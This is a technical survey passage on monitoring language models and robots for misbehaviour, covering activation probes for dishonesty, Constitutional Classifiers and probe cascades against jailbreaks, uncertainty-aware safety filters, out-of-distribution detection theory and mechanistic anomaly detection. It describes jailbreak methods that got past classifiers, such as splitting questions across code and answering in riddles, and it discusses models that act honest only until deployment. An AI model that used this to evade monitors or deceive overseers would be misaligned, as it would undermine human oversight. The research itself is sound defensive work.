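A developer who wants to detect rare misbehaviour may have thousands of recordings of normal work and only a few of the misbehaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, simulated this situation with two tasks. One was detecting spam from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, with 1,750 ordinary emails for comparison. The other was detecting dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B, with 340 honest ones.

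Researchers trained probes on examples of the target behaviour together with either all the ordinary examples or only as many ordinary examples as target ones. With one to ten target examples, using all the ordinary data raised the AUROC of the five best kinds of probe by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 target examples, the gains were 0.000 for spam and 0.007 for dishonesty. A plausible explanation is that a probe trained on few target examples can easily treat unrelated variation in activations as a signal, and more ordinary data make this less likely.

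Having GPT-4o-mini write variations on the known spam also helped. Doubling the number of examples this way raised the AUROC by 0.026, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples. Using ten or twenty times as many examples made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the style of the generated text. In a series of Qwen3 models, probes on larger models tended to need fewer examples, though the trend was uneven.

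A handful of examples can thus be enough to train a good probe on these tasks, but spam is an easy concept for a language model. The additional ordinary emails also reduced the share of spam text messages that the probes caught, by about three percentage points at an FPR of 1% with one to ten target examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim don't expect success on spam to guarantee success on new and complex kinds of misalignment.

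### Turning a written policy into examples

Developers who lack harmful examples can also describe what they want to forbid and have a language model write the examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, did this at Anthropic to stop jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They began with a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemistry, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and restricts explaining how to purify certain dangerous chemicals.

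For each category, a model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, writes questions, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Another prompted model removes any accidental refusals. Software then creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and a language model generates further attacks. The researchers add harmless conversations collected from contractors and train two language models on the combined data, one to check the user's request and the other to check the answer as the protected model writes it.

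People impose the policy, but the classifiers learn the boundary from labelled examples. Unlike a *GAVEL* rule, the constitution shapes only the training data and isn't applied to individual decisions. Changing a clause has no effect until the developers generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. They also can't tell from the score which clause a conversation violated. But the policy can be much more nuanced than a formula over 23 elements, and the classifiers learn from the harmless categories what not to flag.

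Paid testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the first version and failed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. But that version was too cautious for everyday use, as it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A later version, with a constitution limited to chemical weapons, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from the service and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test with new kinds of jailbreak, it blocked 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the model's safety training alone. The testers never attacked this later version, so their results don't show how well it resists human attackers.

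### Adding probes to the classifiers

These classifiers read text, but their training examples can also be used to fit a probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) added a probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* after testers found ways around the earlier system. Some testers had scattered a forbidden question across a long piece of code. Others had the model answer in riddles that looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the answer. The new classifiers therefore read each answer together with the request.

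The probe joins the activations of every layer of the protected model into one long vector and computes a weighted sum for each token. During training, the researchers average this score over 16 tokens so that one unusual token can't cause an alarm. Each label applies to a whole conversation, but a harmful conversation may begin innocently. The researchers therefore weight each position in proportion to e^z, where z is the averaged score, because equal weights would push the probe to raise its score on harmless openings. If two positions have scores of −4 and 2, the second gets 99.8% of the weight. Training then doesn't penalize the probe for treating an opening as harmless, but it heavily penalizes a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation.

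In the main experiments, a larger constitutional classifier supplied the probe's labels, adding another learned step between the written policy and the boundary. The researchers compared monitors on about 7,000 earlier jailbreak attempts, setting each threshold so that the monitor would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. The best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did nearly as well as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model, but flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

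The two also made different mistakes, and combining them worked better than either alone. In the final system, the probe monitors every conversation and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The decision then depends on

z = 0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score).

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −4, the result is −0.7, so the classifier outweighs the probe. An alarm from the probe alone therefore uses some computation but doesn't block an answer. This means the probe's threshold can be much lower than if its alarm alone were enough to refuse a request.

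Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The refusal rates below come from production traffic, and the vulnerabilities come from separate tests in which people tried to break each system. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost | Refusals in production | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
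|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier reading requests with answers | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The production figures for the final system come from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that began in December 2025. The system scored live traffic without affecting what users saw. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Some of the flagged traffic may have been flagged correctly, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of all traffic.

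The reduction in compute is large, but the improvement in refusals is smaller than it appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their table gives 0.073% for the previous generation, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

The evidence of greater robustness is also limited. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. But at the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none if attempts are independent. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. Expert testers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks in the system with two classifiers and no probe, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

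### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

A latent safety filter relies on a world model, which may make wrong predictions about situations its training recordings don't cover. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images in which a simulated car never entered a forbidden area. When they had the model predict what would happen if the car drove in, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter trained on such predictions learns that driving into the area is harmless.

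The false recovery also makes the error hard to detect, because the predicted activation looks ordinary. Seo and colleagues therefore measure how familiar the step is, meaning the current activation together with the proposed action. They train several networks to predict the next activation and compute

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where each prediction is a probability distribution and H measures how spread out it is. If all the networks predict the same noisy outcome, the two terms are equal and u is zero. If each confidently predicts something different, their average is more spread out than any one of them, and u is high. The measure is thus meant to react to the networks' lack of knowledge and ignore randomness that they have learned to expect.

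Their filter, UNISafe, combines the declared failures with a limit ε on this disagreement:

ℓ̃ = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ℓ(z) is the failure classifier's output, negative for failures, and κ sets the scale. Suppose ℓ(z) is 2, u is 1.4, and both ε and κ are 1. Then ℓ̃ is min(2, −0.4) = −0.4, so the filter treats the state as a failure although the classifier sees nothing wrong. The filter then works out, as basic latent safety filters do, from which states the robot can no longer avoid failure.

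People declare part of the unsafe set, and the rest is determined from data. The researchers set ε by conformal prediction on held-out recordings, which limits false alarms on new recordings from the same source but does not guarantee that the filter will catch unfamiliar dangers. Since the recordings can include failures, the region within ε differs slightly from one fitted to benign data. ε is used to tell familiar steps from unfamiliar ones, and the classifier identifies which steps are unsafe.

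In the car simulation, Seo and colleagues first tested the limit alone, with 1,000 safe recordings and no examples of failure. The filter correctly identified 93% of the safe states and 95% of the unsafe ones. When they raised ε by 0.3, it identified only 43% of the unsafe states, so the result depended heavily on calibration.

They then had a simulated robot arm pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each filter supervised the same controller from 1,000 random starting positions:

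| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Declared failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Trained only on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, without separating randomness from ignorance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The filter in the third row is a benign-fitted design because it treats everything unlike the successful runs as a failure. Adding the declared failures and examples of them reduced failures from 28% to 20%, but the success rate rose by only one percentage point, because most of the prevented failures became runs in which the robot never finished. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a dropped block does and whether an operator has to rescue a stalled robot.

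The researchers also used UNISafe on a real robot arm pulling blocks from a Jenga tower. They trained the world model on 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure. When they replayed 50 sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse, it fell less often with UNISafe than with a filter based only on the declared failures.

### Adjusting the limit to observed errors

Several networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show this with a simulated car that goes 1.5 times as fast as expected in a slippery zone. UNISafe's networks disagreed no more inside the zone than outside it, and the car hit an obstacle. In a more complex task, moving a globe to a shelf without toppling a vase, the networks disagreed so often that the robot frequently stalled.

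Cao and Bansal don't ask whether a situation is familiar. They compare the activation that the world model predicted with the one the encoder computes from the next camera image. The distance between them is an observed error, e. The filter then considers every activation within a radius q of its next prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds there:

V̄(ẑ) = min{ V(z) : ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q }.

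The filter hardly interferes when recent predictions have been accurate and q is small, but it intervenes earlier as poor predictions make q grow. The safe region therefore shrinks or expands while the robot is working, even though the failure condition and the trained value function V stay the same.

The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, a method that adjusts a limit after every observation. Suppose the designers want e to exceed q on 20% of steps, and the adjustment rate is 0.05. The method starts at the 80th percentile of past errors. It moves up four percentage points after a step on which e exceeds q, and down one point after any other step. One miss balances four successes, which gives the intended 20% in the long run. A calibration set provides a maximum radius, because activations too far from the prediction may not correspond to anything physically possible.

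The researchers compared four filters on a real robot arm in 480 runs, using recorded movements for tipping a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Under familiar conditions, all four prevented many of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, only UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. When the camera images arrived late, the best of the other filters rescued half as many runs as the new one. UNISafe may have underreacted to the late images because they look familiar.

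UNISafe had the fewest failures in the vase task when the researchers made the world model's timing wrong or delayed its images. The new filter completed more runs under those conditions because it let the robot resume the task once the predictions improved. However, the filter reacts only after an error has appeared, and it needs about 40 milliseconds per step, more than twice as long as the others.

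Cao and Bansal also prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius, assuming that new runs resemble the calibration runs. With the settings for the tomato task, there is at least a 75% chance that the error exceeds the radius on no more than about 56% of the steps in a 150-step, ten-second run. The theorem concerns prediction errors, so even a much tighter limit wouldn't guarantee that the tomato lands in the bin. The filter's interventions can also violate the assumption by causing movements that don't appear in the calibration runs.

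## What does research on out-of-distribution detection say about regions fitted to normal data?

Fitting a safe region only to normal data relies on the idea that a monitor can recognise unfamiliar inputs without having seen examples of them. Researchers in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection have tested this idea for about a decade, mostly on image classifiers. They have also proved limits on what any algorithm can learn from normal data alone.

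### The task and two kinds of score

In a typical test, researchers take a classifier trained on one collection of images, which they treat as normal. A detector scores new images from that collection and images from a second one, and the researchers check how well the scores separate the two groups. The second collection may differ by a semantic shift, in which the images show something the classifier has no label for, such as an airplane when its only labels are cat and dog. It may also differ by a covariate shift, in which the label still applies but the image looks different, such as a cartoon of a cat.

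Benchmarks also distinguish near-OOD images, which resemble the normal ones, from far-OOD images, which clearly differ. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) uses the grouping from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. When the normal data are CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, the near-OOD images are the similar pictures in CIFAR-10 and the far-OOD images are handwritten digits. When the normal data are ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the near-OOD images come from NINCO, a hand-checked set of objects outside those classes, and the far-OOD images are pictures of textures.

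Feature-based detectors read the activation of the last layer before the answer, whose values researchers call features. They measure how far it lies from the training data, often by Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Logit-based detectors read the network's raw class scores, or logits. The simplest converts the logits l₁, l₂, … into probabilities,

p_k = e^(l_k) / (e^(l₁) + e^(l₂) + …),

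and treats an image as unfamiliar if the largest probability is low. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a largest probability of 0.94, whereas 3, 3 and 0 give 0.49.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability score in 2016. Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced the Mahalanobis detector in 2018, and many variants of both have followed. Both kinds of detector define a safe region in representation space, because the network computes the logits used in the softmax score from its features.

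### Far away, uncertain, or from somewhere else

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that feature-based detectors test whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, while logit-based detectors test whether the classifier is unsure which of its labels to choose. They argue that neither tests whether the input comes from a different distribution. The results often match what such a test would find, but nothing in a classifier's training ensures that they do.

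Li and colleagues showed why in a small experiment. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis detector separated the dogs from the normal pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because a network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs.

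To find out how common such overlap is in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both normal and OOD images. They used four networks trained on ImageNet. The OOD images included ImageNet-OOD, which comes from a larger ImageNet collection and shows only classes outside the usual 1,000. Even the oracle couldn't cleanly separate these from the normal images. They call its remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method. This is slightly too strong, since a linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary and a curved one might do better. Still, a detector trained without OOD images has much less information than the oracle.

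### The relevant directions

Often the features contain the necessary information, but only in a few directions, and Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in all of them. Suppose there are 768 directions and normal data follow a bell curve in each. The squared distance of a normal image is then about 768, give or take 39. If an unfamiliar image deviates by five standard deviations in one direction, its squared distance rises by 25, which is less than the ordinary variation. With only 32 directions, including that one, the typical squared distance is 32, give or take 8, so the same increase is about three times the ordinary variation.

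Li and colleagues measured the size of this effect with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. They applied it to normal and OOD features together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it removed nearly all the error that the oracle showed was avoidable.

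Choosing the directions requires examples of the OOD images, and the choice didn't transfer to other kinds of OOD images. The best 32 directions for detecting ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at detecting textures and images from iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plant and animal species.

Lee and Kang found the same problem with detectors trained on OOD examples. They tested each detector on new images from the OOD collections used in training, and then on a collection left out of training. For a linear boundary on the features, the AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.917 with ImageNet as the normal data, and from 0.945 to 0.747 with CIFAR-100. A score that used no OOD examples reached 0.891 with ImageNet and 0.808 with CIFAR-100, so training on OOD examples still helped with ImageNet but hurt with CIFAR-100.

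They explain the drop geometrically. Let Δ be the displacement from the mean of the normal features to the mean of the new OOD collection, and θ the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the collections used for training. For a linear detector, the loss of separation is

‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ),

with lengths and angles measured relative to the data's spread. If the new collection lies 3 units from the normal data at an angle of 60 degrees, the detector can use only 1.5 of those units. Across 274 combinations of network and input, this formula ranked the measured losses almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

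Tuning a single number on one OOD collection caused no such loss. This suggests that, for safe regions too, using a few harmful examples to set one constant is much less risky than using them to choose the boundary's direction. It is also a reason for caution about the correction that Chen, Kur and colleagues fitted for language models, because the 1% of unfamiliar benign text they used came from the same kinds of text as the test.

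### Uncertainty about labels

Logit-based detectors also have trouble with normal images that are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects with equally valid labels. Networks assign these lower confidence than other normal images, and logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks can also assign high confidence to kinds of images that were not in their training data. Striped patterns from the textures collection received the same range of confidence as normal photographs.

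Such errors are frequent at realistic thresholds. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of normal images passed, which is an FPR of 5% in the terms used here. Across 14 networks and three OOD collections, the probability score also let through 66.5% of the OOD images on average. (The OOD literature calls this share "FPR@95" because it counts an OOD image that passes as the false positive.)

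### Remedies that help only in part

Larger networks trained on more varied images do better, but ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, still let through 45% to 56% of the OOD images in that test, depending on the collection. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error for this network remained above 5%, and the best of six real detectors did worse. Some apparent gains from scale may also come from familiarity, because Li and colleagues found that performance on ImageNet-OOD jumped for networks whose pretraining included the larger collection those images come from.

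Another remedy, outlier exposure, adds OOD examples to the classifier's training and rewards it for spreading its probability evenly over all labels on those examples. In a test on CIFAR-10, this improved the detection of most new classes, though not of handwritten digits. However, it reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10% on normal subjects with an altered appearance, because the network had learned to make low-confidence predictions on images that it should have been able to classify.

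Designers can instead give the classifier an extra label for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

They also criticise the use of disagreement between models, which the robot filter UNISafe relies on. With more normal data, the plausible models become more alike, so they disagree less even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their experiment, more training data made detection worse. However, the experiment varied only one linear layer, whose behaviour everywhere depends on relatively few parameters. Larger networks could agree on all the normal data and still disagree elsewhere, so the result doesn't rule out methods like UNISafe.

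### Why a good probability model can be a poor detector

Whether an input x probably came from another source depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), where p(x) is the probability density of normal data. Normal data provide information only about the denominator. This limits perhaps the most natural approach, which is to skip the classifier and flag inputs where p(x) is low.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with normal data that follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD data that follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under the correct density for the normal data, −2 and 2 are equally unusual, even though OOD data are far more common around 2. Using this density to detect OOD data gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, rates points as more unusual the further right they lie and reaches 0.921, the highest AUROC possible for these data.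 If the OOD data were centred on −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would drop to 0.079, while the correct one's would stay at 0.855. The best detector therefore depends on where the OOD data are, and a model that describes normal data better may not detect OOD data better.

Real features also showed a conflict between fitting normal data and detecting outliers. The Mahalanobis detector is in effect a density model with one bell-shaped cluster per class. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike, the model fit normal features less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better.

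Density models of images can fail even on obvious differences. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists earlier results for models of CIFAR-10, a set of images of animals and vehicles, tested on photographs of house numbers. The likelihood from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, had an AUROC of 0.091, which means that when a house number was paired with a CIFAR-10 image, the house number had the higher likelihood about 91% of the time. Two scores intended to correct this problem reached only 0.064 and 0.143.

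One reason is that the densest place may contain almost no data. Points from a high-dimensional bell curve nearly all lie at about the same distance from the centre, even though the density is highest at the centre. Some detectors therefore test whether a point is typical, for example whether it lies at about that distance. One such test reached 0.870 on the house numbers but 0.548 on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on the quantity someone chooses to measure. For example, a point at the centre has an unusual length, but its coordinates average 0, which is typical.

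### Where the methods work

Even if detectors are designed to answer the wrong question, as this argument holds, they can still give correct results. Barkley and colleagues fitted a single ellipsoid to the features of DINOv3, a network pretrained on unlabeled images, without changing the network. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* reports results for a model that compares images with text. The table gives AUROCs from both.

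| Normal data | Detector | Clearly different images | Similar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ellipsoid, largest DINOv3 tested | 0.983 (house numbers) | 0.970 (CIFAR-100) |
| CIFAR-10 | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) | 1.000 (handwritten digits) | 0.918 (CIFAR-100) |
| ImageNet | Same method | 0.967 (textures) | 0.842 (NINCO) |

With 200 ImageNet classes as the normal data, the ellipsoid scored 0.908 on NINCO and 0.865 on SSB-hard, another near-OOD collection. With features from the smallest DINOv3 network, it scored only 0.700 and 0.714. Barkley and colleagues also tested a more elaborate detector on the same features. Its average score differed from the ellipsoid's by 0.093 on the smallest network and by 0.005 on the largest, so the shape of the region mattered little when the features were good. They saw a similar trend in text models.

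These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' argument, which mainly concerns classifiers trained only on the normal classes. The ellipsoid is fitted only to normal data, but its coordinates come from DINOv3, whose training was much broader and wasn't limited to what separates those classes.

With weaker features, even clearly different images can be hard to detect. For ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.898 on textures but 0.637 on iNaturalist, though OpenOOD classes both datasets as far from ImageNet. Broad pretraining also has limits. *ICONIC-444* (2026) reports poor results for three CLIP-based detectors on specialised industrial images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set.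 At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, every detector based on a supervised network also accepted most of these OOD images.

Some reported failures come from faults in the benchmark. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned memos that were supposed to be unfamiliar. However, both the network's training data and the detector's normal data included memos. Removing them from both raised the AUROC to 0.911. Balachandran presents this finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' criticism, since a gap remained in 19 tests without the fault. In those tests, a classifier trained with labels could use the signals to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, but no detector fitted to normal data alone did as well.

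### What normal data can't teach

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no algorithm can learn from normal data alone to detect every possible kind of out-of-distribution data, because the same normal data are compatible with situations that require opposite decisions.

For the precise version, let R_in(h) be the share of normal cases that a rule h rejects, R_out(h) the share of OOD cases that it accepts, and α the share of OOD cases in use. The overall error is

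R(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h).

OOD detection is learnable for a set of situations if one algorithm, given n normal examples, gets within ε(n) of the lowest error available in every one of them, on average over the examples drawn, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. When α is unknown, this requires that

min R = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out

for every α. In other words, some rule must come as close as possible to both minimums at once.

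The condition fails when normal and OOD values overlap. Suppose normal values are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and OOD values evenly from 1 to 3. Accepting everything makes R_in zero and rejecting everything makes R_out zero, so the right-hand side is always zero. But values between 1 and 2 can be normal or OOD, so any rule makes some errors there. If 10% of cases are OOD, accepting these values gives an overall error of 5% and rejecting them gives 45%. If 90% are OOD, the two figures swap. The normal recordings are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from them which choice gives the lower error.

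AUROC doesn't depend on α, but the best ranking still depends on where the OOD values lie. In the example, the best ranking treats values from 1 to 2 as more suspicious than those from 0 to 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. If the OOD values ran from −1 to 1 instead, that ranking would give 0.625, and the best ranking would treat values from 0 to 1 as more suspicious than those from 1 to 2. Again, we can't tell from the normal data which case applies.

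Detection can be unlearnable even when normal and OOD inputs don't overlap. Suppose someone secretly selects half of the whole numbers from 1 to a million as normal and treats the rest as OOD. A thousand recordings of normal cases would reveal at most 1,000 of the 500,000 normal numbers and give no information about the others. A detector that accepted only the recorded numbers would reject at least 99.8% of new normal cases, and accepting any others would be a guess. Fang and colleagues proved that, for standard neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Activations stored on a computer meet this condition, but they have far too many possible values for that to help in practice.

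### Conditions that restore learnability

The secret list is impossible to learn because knowing that one number is normal says nothing about its neighbours. Designers who can rule out such cases have better prospects. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, worked out which assumptions are enough. They also use a weaker definition of success, in which enough recordings will eventually do, but nobody can say in advance how many. Their results are:

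| What designers know in advance | Learnable eventually? | Can they know how many recordings suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and OOD data don't overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the normal data fit within a known diameter |
| They don't overlap, and the density of one of them changes no faster than a known limit | Yes | Yes, if the normal data fit within a known diameter |
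| They don't overlap, and the normal data occupy a convex region | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
| As in the previous row, and the normal data have a density | Yes | No, even with a known diameter |

When the distance τ is known, the algorithm draws a ball of radius τ around every recording and accepts any point inside a ball. No OOD point can lie in these balls, and with enough recordings they cover nearly all the normal data. In high dimensions, this can require a very large number of recordings. For example, covering a cube with cubes half as wide takes 4 in two dimensions but about a million in twenty.

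A limit on how fast the density changes has a similar effect. The density of OOD data must be zero at every normal point, so if it can rise only slowly, few OOD cases lie close to a recording. This covers some near-OOD problems, whose feasibility Fang and colleagues had left open.

A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the normal region is convex, the algorithm can safely accept every weighted average of recorded points, which is the idea behind the Safety Polytope. This approach fails if nearly all the normal data lie exactly on the edge of a disc, because a polygon through any finite number of those points misses almost all of the edge. Requiring the data to have a density excludes this case, because no share of the data can then lie on a curve or at a single point.

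Fang and colleagues give other sufficient conditions. For example, normal and OOD data together may be known to fill a certain space without very sparse or very dense patches. If the available rules also include a perfect one and aren't too complex, an algorithm can treat places without normal data as OOD. They conclude that researchers should design different algorithms for different scenarios instead of expecting one to work everywhere.

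### Origin and consequences

The theorems apply to any two sources of data, including benign activations as the "normal" data and harmful ones as the "OOD" data. Benign recordings alone can't establish that harmful activations lie at least a distance τ away, or that the two don't overlap. Designers who fit a region to benign activations have to get that information elsewhere or assume it. A written rule is one way to supply outside information, though the theorems don't show that the rule will be right.

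The experiments apply less directly to language models. Most of them use image classifiers trained on a fixed list of labels, and that training does little to encourage a classifier to represent anything beyond what separates the labels. Language models learn from a much wider range of material, so their activations may retain differences that those classifiers discard. The problem of irrelevant directions seems more likely to apply, because a language model's layer also has thousands of coordinates and a particular kind of misbehaviour may affect only a few.

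A more basic difference is that OOD detection concerns where an input came from, while safety depends on what happens next. Li and colleagues point out that people often want a model to handle changed inputs, such as scans from a different hospital, rather than reject them.

Because a classifier gets some of its training images wrong, Guérin and colleagues removed those images before fitting their monitors, which made the monitors better. They also found that ranking monitors by how well they detected out-of-distribution inputs didn't identify the ones best at catching the classifier's mistakes.

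## Does unusual internal activity reveal unwanted behaviour in language models?

A model can give an ordinary answer to an ordinary question but arrive at it in an unusual way. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch such cases by comparing how a model produces an output with how it produces outputs on a trusted set. It flags the output if the reason seems different, so nobody has to define the bad reasons in advance. Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means finding out what a model knows when people can't rely on its answers.

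### The normal reason for an output

In ARC's example, a model predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show over the next hour, and people use its predictions to choose a plan for protecting the diamond. In the trusted set, the diamond always appears on camera because it is really there. Under a new plan, the model again predicts that the diamond will appear. The diamond may be safe, or a thief may swap it for a fake between two frames of video. The video looks the same in both cases, but after a swap the usual explanation, that light keeps reflecting off the same stable object, no longer holds.

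An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags unusual inputs, whereas ARC wants to detect when a model processes an input in an unusual way. A model may process a strange input normally or an innocuous one abnormally. Checking for unusual processing might also catch a model that answers honestly during training only in order to be deployed, and starts giving false answers afterwards. The same parts of the network may produce both the honest and the false answers, but for different reasons.

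ARC suggests a cautious rule for deciding which reasons to accept. Suppose people know only that bad reasons account for at most a share ε of the trusted cases. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of those cases could then be the complete set of good ones, so a new case passes only if every such set explains it. For example, suppose three reasons account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of trusted cases, and ε is 1%. The first two cover 99.5%, so they could be the only good reasons, and a new case that depends on the third raises an alarm. A case that depends on the second passes, because the other two cover only 90.5%, which is below the required 99%.

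To apply this rule, designers need a way to find the explanations for a model's behaviour. ARC didn't have one, and described finding a precise notion of "explanation" as a main goal. Most experiments instead use a benign-fitted region, which researchers fit to activations from trusted cases. They assume that if the model acts for a different reason, its activations will fall outside the region.

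### Unfamiliar cases and hard cases

ARC also warned that such a detector could raise false alarms. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted set, a clever defence that stops a thief is, like tampering, a new reason for the diamond to remain visible on camera. The detector may therefore flag the defence as readily as it flags tampering.

Operators who can stop the system and examine every unfamiliar case can tolerate such alarms. ARC thinks this approach may be enough to catch a model that turns deceptive after deployment, except where even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic. Other operators want to rely on the model for questions whose answers people can't check. They can collect trusted examples only from easy questions, whose answers they can verify, but they need a detector that also accepts honest answers to hard questions as normal.

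ARC's possible remedy is to add a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, its safety explains both readings, whether or not anyone tried to steal it, but this explanation fails if a thief has faked them. A detector could therefore check whether the readings have their usual common cause and ignore what happened before that. ARC set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

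### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test that requires generalising from easy to hard questions. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice, and to follow a faulty rule that is sometimes right when it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob says a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. For addition questions, he increases the first digit of the correct sum by one, so 12 + 14 becomes 36.

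The researchers fitted their detector only on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each set. They trained a probe at every layer to predict her answer, and combined the probes' outputs into a vector with one number per layer. The score was the Mahalanobis distance between this vector and the mean vector for Alice's easy questions. They then tested how well the score separated Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest quarter of the questions.

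With the best types of probe, the AUROC averaged 0.95 across 11 sets of questions. It was close to 1 on nearly all the sets where the models had clearly learned to answer differently for Bob. But Alice's hard questions may also score higher than the easy ones used to fit the detector, which Mallen and colleagues acknowledge could make the threshold difficult to choose.

### More names and another model

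A detector could also succeed in this test by reacting to a name, because every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". EleutherAI, the research group behind the experiment, therefore trained new models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and incorrectly when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted set used only four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve together with twelve Bob-like ones.

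On Mistral 7B, the best average AUROC for a detector fitted only to trusted examples was now 0.87. Other changes could explain part of the difference from 0.95, but Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) also compared the old and new names using the same model and detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. The additional names made detection worse, or no better, on every set of questions except modular addition.

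They then repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows AUROCs averaged over their detectors. The arithmetic row is the average of the published results for five sets.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn the faulty rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
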